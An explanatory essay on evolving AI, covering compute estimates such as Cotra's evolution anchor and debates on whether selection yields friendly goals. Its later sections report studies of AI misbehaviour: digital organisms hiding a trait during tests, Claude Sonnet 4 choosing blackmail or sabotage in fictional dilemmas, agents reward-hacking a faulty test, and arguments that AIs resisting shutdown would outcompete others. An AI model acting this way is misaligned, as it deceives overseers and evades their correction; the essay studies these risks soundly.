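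Shulman and Bostrom also used an argument about timing from the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose intelligence requires several steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that complete n such steps in time, a share of about f^n finish within the first fraction f of the habitable period. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into a period of roughly 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, about 22% of successful planets would be as early as ours. With 20 steps, only about 1% would be, so a long series of lucky accidents is unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom also inferred that our ancestors have got through no more than one hard step since they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago.

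We can infer very little from the same reasoning about how hard each step was. A planet where intelligence evolves must have got through every step in time, so a step that normally takes a trillion years will look much like one that normally takes ten billion. Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did here, we should expect to have appeared earlier, but if it usually takes far longer, we would see what we do see. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence moderately supports the claim that evolving intelligence is not exceptionally hard, at least once nervous systems exist.

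The more luck evolution needed to produce intelligence, the more computation it would take to repeat the process on a computer. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like Earth, a reliable search would need about a million times the computation that evolution used on Earth.

### Counting the world's neurons

To estimate the computation for one Earth, Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent metabolism. They took 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at once. Simulating one neuron for one second takes from about one operation, in models that lump many neurons together, to about 10^10 in the most detailed models. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year means running it a billion times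 faster than real time.

They estimated that evolving intelligence would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second for a year. Their own inputs give about 10^34 for the lower figure, so 10^31 looks like a mistake, but it doesn't affect their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 operations per second, and they judged that even another century of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips, would not close the gap.

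An engineer could avoid much of the waste in natural evolution, which also develops immune systems and keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Natural evolution often selects against intelligence, because big brains burn energy and grow slowly, and learning is of little use to an animal that will soon be eaten. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, make the tests gradually harder, and stop each one long before the end of a natural lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom said that this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they had no good basis for choosing. This uncertainty matters more than anything else in the calculation. The estimates range from about an hour on a graphics card, with the largest reduction and the neuron model that needs the least computation, to more computation than anyone could manage this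 century, with the smallest reduction.

### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known version of the estimate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable. The draft report used six biological quantities as guides to how much computation training such a system might take. The largest, the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied three numbers:

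- **Time:** about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- **Animals alive at a typical moment:** 10^21, based on estimates for nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms.
- **Computation per animal:** 10^4 FLOP per second, for a worm with about 7,500 connections between its neurons.

The product is 10^41 FLOP, but Cotra rounded freely. Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, and the same passage also gives the period as "~1 billion years", which would make the total about 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

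The corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range also comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations when the yearly rate is converted to a total. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both calculations assume that the world's animals together perform about 10^25 operations a second. If the neurons were simulated in more detail, the total could be ten billion times higher.

Cotra did not think the evolution anchor was the most likely guide, and gave it 10% of the weight in the forecast. Another 80% went to possibilities that required less computation, and the last 10% to the chance that even 10^41 FLOP would be too little with the methods of 2020. One reason Cotra thought that chance was low was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training used about 10^23 FLOP, which on Cotra's main figures is what nature's nervous systems together perform in about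 a hundredth of a second. If AI developers needed as much computation as evolution did to produce a given level of ability, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

Cotra's forecast put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the forecast's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), thought even the revised date was probably too late. He thought the main error was underestimating how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The choice of anchors mattered much less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out.

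### An estimate or an upper bound

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that a total for one is no guide to the other. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, the computation required depends on how much engineers know, which cannot be determined from biology. He recalled that in around 2006 he saw an estimate of about 10^43 operations for evolution and thought it absurdly high. He said its appeal was that it described a way to get a mind without any idea how to design one.

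Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that critics had mistaken the purpose of the exercise. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets* he called the evolution anchor "a particularly conservative soft upper bound". Yudkowsky's argument does little to weaken that claim, because if 10^43 was predictably too high, as he said, then it was an upper bound, though perhaps not a useful one.

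A more difficult objection is that the true amount of computation might be higher. Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP includes only the animals' brains, but a programmer would also have to simulate the world they evolved in, including weather, food and other animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of how much computation this would add. Nuño Sempere's estimates range from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to Cotra's total. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 FLOP. The paper also lists an adjustment by Ege Erdil for the possibility that Earth was lucky to produce intelligence, which adds up to six orders of magnitude.

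Simulating every molecule is surely unnecessary, and Shulman and Bostrom expected an artificial world designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. But nobody knows how simple the world can be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the coarsest world in which intelligence could still evolve, and made little progress. The artificial worlds tried so far, such as Tierra and Avida, took little computation to run, and evolution in them stalled. The anchor is therefore a bound only if intelligence could evolve in a world that takes fairly little computation to simulate.

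Actual training runs use far less computation than the anchor. Developers rarely publish their totals, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. At the growth rate Alexander reported, 3.6 times a year, the largest runs of late 2026 would use a few times 10^27 FLOP. The anchor, at 10^41, is tens of trillions of times larger. Today's AI chips perform roughly 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would consume all the electricity the world now generates for more than 400 million years.

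Models trained on this tiny fraction of the anchor can already finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So 10^41 is far too high an estimate of the computation engineers need to build general intelligence by the best available method. It is still an upper bound, but it is so high that it rules out very little. The success of current models doesn't show how much computation evolution from scratch would take, because they learned by gradient descent from text written by people, whose brains natural selection had already shaped.

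### One score against a billion directions

Ahuja and Schmidt also recorded that the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn suggested cutting the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, each with strength 0, and the correct strength for each is 1. If the error is the sum of the squared shortfalls, it starts at 1,000. Gradient descent calculates a direction and a slope for every connection, and in a problem this simple, one step of the right size removes all the error. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network three times.

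An evolutionary algorithm does not have those 1,000 directions. If each mutant moves every connection up or down by 0.04 at random, most of the changes cancel out, because moving up helps and moving down hurts. A mutant beats its parent only if it has at least about 20 more upward moves than downward ones, which happens about a quarter of the time. If the algorithm keeps each mutant that beats its parent, the error starts at 1,000 and falls by an average of about 0.4 per trial. Halving it takes about 1,700 trials, even if the mutations shrink at the ideal rate.

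Bigger mutations don't help, because they do more harm than good. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of connections, so a network with a billion connections would need about 1.7 billion trials to halve its error. Real networks are more complicated than this one, and gradient descent needs many steps to train them. But each step still calculates which way to adjust every connection.

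### Evolving a model that already works

In 2025, evolution worked on large language models, although this arithmetic suggests it should be hopeless. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Xin Qiu, Yulu Gan and colleagues used it to adjust all the parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths) of models with up to 8 billion of them. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each, scores them, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. Qiu's team used only 30 copies per generation. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, their method beat two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely.

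Thirty copies over a thousand generations would be 30,000 trials. By the estimate above, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 12 billion trials just to halve its error. The numbers differ because Qiu's models had already been trained. They could read the puzzle, do arithmetic and write out an answer, so evolution only had to make them do this more reliably.

Sadhika Malladi and colleagues had offered a mathematical explanation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023). They tuned models by comparing scores after small random changes, without calculating gradients. They showed that the number of trials need not grow with the number of parameters if the error surface curves sharply in only a few directions, and argued that this is roughly true of a well-trained model given a suitable prompt. In the 1,000-connection example, every direction mattered equally,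 which is the worst case.

In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Phillip Isola made random changes to a trained model, kept the variants that scored best on a task, and combined their answers by vote. This single round of selection was competitive with standard methods of further training when the models were large, but in small models useful variants were too rare for random sampling to find. Pre-training on a great deal of text had apparently left the large models close to many good solutions.

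Starting without a trained model takes much more computation. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues found a more efficient way to generate and test the noisy copies, and used it to train a small language model from scratch without gradients. They needed populations in the hundreds of thousands, whereas Qiu's team had tuned far larger models with populations of 30. Molloy's proposal to begin with intelligent digital agents is now practical, but only because gradient descent can produce the agents.

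## Whether selection can give a mind the goals its makers want

### Culling the unfriendly

The Extropians subscribers who argued about what it would take to evolve an AI also argued about whether anyone could breed it to be friendly. In the thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Molloy (2000) argued that its makers could, because an evolving AI would pass through many stages before it matched a human, and they could cull any unfriendly prototypes along the way. Leitl (2000) had responded to this plan earlier in the thread with "derisive laughter" and two objections, undecidability and containment.

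Undecidability is a result from the theory of computation that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a given thing. This proves less than Leitl wanted, because breeders don't have to judge every possible program. They could discard every candidate they can't verify, as long as some useful ones remain. The more practical difficulty is that they can run only a limited number of tests. If a candidate does something harmful in one situation in a million, a thousand random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

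Leitl's point about containment makes this problem worse. People will make many copies of a useful AI and run them for a long time, so a hidden tendency will eventually appear, or some copy will mutate into something dangerous. A harm that occurs in one situation in a million would occur about a thousand times in a billion situations.

In the same message, Leitl called evolutionary algorithms by far the simplest route to robust intelligence, and he did not conclude that people should build AI some other way. A year earlier, in *Singularity?* (Leitl, 1999), he had written that hand-coded AI would never matter, and that AI produced by artificial-life methods would be comparatively easy to make and very dangerous.

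Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, accidentally ran something close to a test of culling, which Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

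Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms responded by evolving to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

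Ofria's organisms were tiny programs with no awareness of being tested. Culling favours candidates that lack the unwanted trait, but it equally favours those that have the trait and don't show it during the test. The organisms were under strong pressure to hide it because fast copying was rewarded everywhere outside the test. Molloy's prototypes would be under similar pressure only if unfriendliness helped them to score well. Ofria's last fix shows that culling can work when it acts on behaviour in the real environment, but the purpose of culling a dangerous AI is to stop it before it behaves dangerously there.

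### Selfish, opaque or merely neglected

In the same thread, Yudkowsky (2000) rejected the idea of controlling an AI after making it. He argued that nobody could put down a superintelligence like a wounded pet, so its makers had to decide what it would want before building it. He proposed designing an AI that would be a friend to humans and would therefore recover from its programmers' mistakes.

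Critics often confuse the complaint that nobody can understand evolved minds with the complaint that such minds will be selfish. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) makes the second complaint. Natural selection has acted mainly on individuals, so it gave humans instincts that centre on themselves. In Yudkowsky's view, evolution added this self-centredness to the mind and intelligence does not require it, so a designed AI would have no selfishness to suppress.

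But his chapter on directed evolution implies that selection does not always make a mind selfish. He imagined breeding AIs for skill at chess. They might evolve an instinct to protect their pawns, but not one to protect their own memory, because nothing in the game threatens it. They would not evolve a separate desire to reproduce either, since they reproduce only by winning. Selection produces selfishness when candidates compete directly to survive, but a breeder can select them for performance at a different task.

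Yudkowsky also worried that the chess contest would preserve only what helped an AI to win. If the original AI also cared about people, a mutation that damaged this concern would not lose it any games, and might free capacity for playing better. With enough computation, the process might produce a superintelligence, and he did not know what it would want. This is a better objection than the one about selfishness, because it applies to any fitness function that omits something its author cares about.

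Yudkowsky said little about opacity. He remarked that evolved programs look less modular and more organic than human ones, but did not give this as a reason to distrust them. De Garis had made more of it, with his claim of unpredictable complexity. Opacity no longer distinguishes evolution from its main rival, because nobody can simply read the goals of a network trained by gradient descent from its connection strengths. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of such networks, long aimed to understand them fully. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted towards more immediate safety work, partly out of concern that people will learn less from models' written reasoning as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

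Yudkowsky described a form of directed evolution that he thought would probably turn out well. Its breeders would start with an AI that was already Friendly, evolve its components separately, protect its goal system from mutation, and test for friendliness as well as ability. In a related proposal, for AIs that oversee their own evolution, two screens would check every mutation, the first using a tenth of the available capacity and the second using all of it. If a harmful mutation got past the first screen, the AIs would abandon the scheme. Yudkowsky expected a thousand harmful mutations to pass the first screen and fail the second before one passed both, so the AIs would have plenty of warning.

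That expectation is reasonable if the two screens have different weaknesses. Ofria's organisms evolved to fit a gap in his test, and they would also have passed a second test with the same gap, however much computation it used. The plan also requires a Friendly AI before evolution starts, so someone would still have to design one.

### The analogy with human evolution

In 2001, Yudkowsky assumed that breeding for chess would at least produce an AI that wanted to win at chess. He later dropped this assumption and extended his pessimism to gradient descent. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), have made human evolution one of their main arguments, including in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

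Natural selection favored our ancestors on a single criterion, how many copies of their genes they left. It produced people who want sex, sweet food, status and the company of their children, rather than people who want to leave as many copies as possible, because those desires usually led to more descendants in the ancestral environment. When contraception let people have sex without reproducing, most welcomed it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies a taste for energy-rich food but supplies almost no energy. They conclude that an AI trained to score well will acquire desires that happened to go with high scores during training. Once it is capable enough to create situations that never came up in training, it may satisfy those desires in ways its makers would hate.

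Soares added in 2022 that an AI's abilities would probably carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour would. He called the moment when the abilities carry over but the good behaviour does not the "sharp left turn". An AI that has learned to plan well can plan in almost any situation, because bad plans fail everywhere and it can learn from the failures, but nothing in the world corrects its goals in the same way.

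The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that the comparison confuses two learning processes. Evolution changes genomes, which build brains with some innate rewards, but people acquire their values through a lifetime of learning rather than from the genome directly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023), he used the same distinction to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until culture allowed humans to pass on what they had learned. Gradient descent adjusts the network that does the learning, so AI training does not lose knowledge in this way and has no comparable sudden gain to make by preserving it.

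In another essay that year, Pope applied the distinction to ice cream. Our ancestors never ate it, but modern people do, and they learn to like it because their reward circuits respond to the sugar and fat. On this account, their liking for ice cream is not a case of learned values going wrong in a new environment. Pope's lesson for AI developers was not to reward bad actions.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's standard would exclude most arguments from historical comparison, since the mechanisms nearly always differ somewhere. That is fair, but a difference in mechanism matters more when the conclusion depends on the mechanism, as it does here. Pope's lesson is still hard to apply in practice, because developers can avoid rewarding bad actions only if they recognise them, and Ofria rewarded concealment for some time without knowing it.

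Pope's reply is also much weaker for evolved minds than for trained ones. In Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms, an outer search may evolve the learning algorithm, which each AI then uses to learn within its own lifetime. Evolution produced humans in the same way, so the human analogy applies almost exactly. It applies less well when evolution adjusts the connection strengths of a finished network, as Qiu's team did with language models, because selection then acts directly on the network whose behaviour it scores.

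One example from biology cannot show how often a learner's goals differ from its training target. Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence, although they used only gradient-based training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, the later training meant to instil good conduct. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. So the behaviour that trainers demonstrate does not by itself determine what a model will value, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, though in this case the researchers had also chosen the documents that made the difference.

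Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how far good behaviour spreads from the cases used to teach it. They put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of them. They then tried several kinds of further training:

- About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%.
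- Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.
- A much smaller set, in which the AI merely advised people who faced dilemmas of their own, also reduced it to about 1%.

The advice also improved behaviour the most on a broader audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas resembling the test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from those in its training.

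The first of these results weakens Molloy's case. The researchers kept only examples of good behaviour, the closest the study came to culling, and the model learned little from them. It learned more when the examples included reasons. A fitness function normally gives a score without reasons. Breeders could also score a candidate's stated reasons, but they would then be selecting for reasons that sound good.

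Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that even the better methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. Lindsey wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The evidence so far suggests that training targets affect what a model wants, but that a model won't simply adopt them.

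### Selection without a breeder

Even if a developer produces an AI with the right goals, selection may still act on its successors after release. In a later message to the Extropians thread, Leitl (2000) warned that if an AI kept rewriting parts of itself, Darwin would "come in through every back door". Two days later, in reply to another message from Leitl, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that a superintelligence would have no reason to split into many competing descendants unless it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense.

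The argument resumed in January 2004 on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded for discussing superintelligence. Yudkowsky held that noticeable selection requires frequent deaths, large heritable differences that affect reproduction, and many generations, in addition to scarce resources and competition. Metzger (2004), in *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, disputed nearly all of these conditions, arguing that single-celled organisms evolve although many have no fixed lifespan, and that even small advantages grow like compound interest.

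Metzger was right about small advantages, but they take time to spread. A variant that starts as one in a million and reproduces 1% faster than its rivals needs about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. With a 50% advantage, it needs 34. No developer has released close to 1,400 generations of a large model, though programs that copied themselves freely could reach that number quickly. Metzger also conceded that future minds would probably design their descendants instead of relying on random mutation. Such a mind can try to give its descendants its own goals, which would leave selection with less variation to act on.

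In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the fullest case that selection will shape AI anyway. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin had identified as sufficient for evolution by natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users will all want different AIs.
- **Inheritance:** new individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers build on previous models and imitate those of their competitors.
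- **Differing success:** some variants spread more than others. People will copy the AIs that work best and drop the rest.

AI development arguably meets all three conditions for natural selection, but they imply only that traits which help an AI spread will become more common. Hendrycks also had to argue that those traits will be selfish, meaning that the AI spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He argued that an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", and will sometimes do better. He also argued that AIs that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to switch off, and that companies that hesitate to hand decisions to such AIs will lose to companies that don't.

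The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet most are friendly because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. In a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) added that competition between airlines has made flying safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

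The airline example depends on customers being able to see the danger. A plane crash is public, but a user may never find out that an AI has deceived them, so the market may reward AIs that only seem honest. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", and Ofria's organisms exploited the same limitation. Dogs are also much less intelligent than their breeders. Metzger cited Russian experiments that domesticated wild animals within a dozen generations as evidence of how fast evolution works. Those experiments also show how much deliberate selection can achieve when the breeder can see the trait.

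The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they went feral, meaning they reproduced on their own and competed to survive. The remaining disagreement is about institutions, and evolutionary theory cannot settle it. Hendrycks expects competition to push people towards giving up control, while Boudry and Friederich expect customers and governments to insist on keeping it.

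Bad behaviour can also spread among AIs without any of them reproducing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that no correct program could pass, and their instructions forbade them to get round it. In the first experiments, which all used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

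This was imitation, since the agents' connection strengths never changed and no agent left more copies of itself by cheating. The habit also did not last well. Agents who had seen cheating accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents who went on to a second problem cheated on it.

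Vaid showed that a trait can pass quickly between AIs, but did not test whether selection makes it permanent. To find out, someone would have to keep or copy the agents whose work the system accepted. With a faulty test like Vaid's, they would keep only agents that cheat, because every honest solution fails. Vaid also left open whether an accepted cheating solution would have lasting effects if it entered later models' training data.
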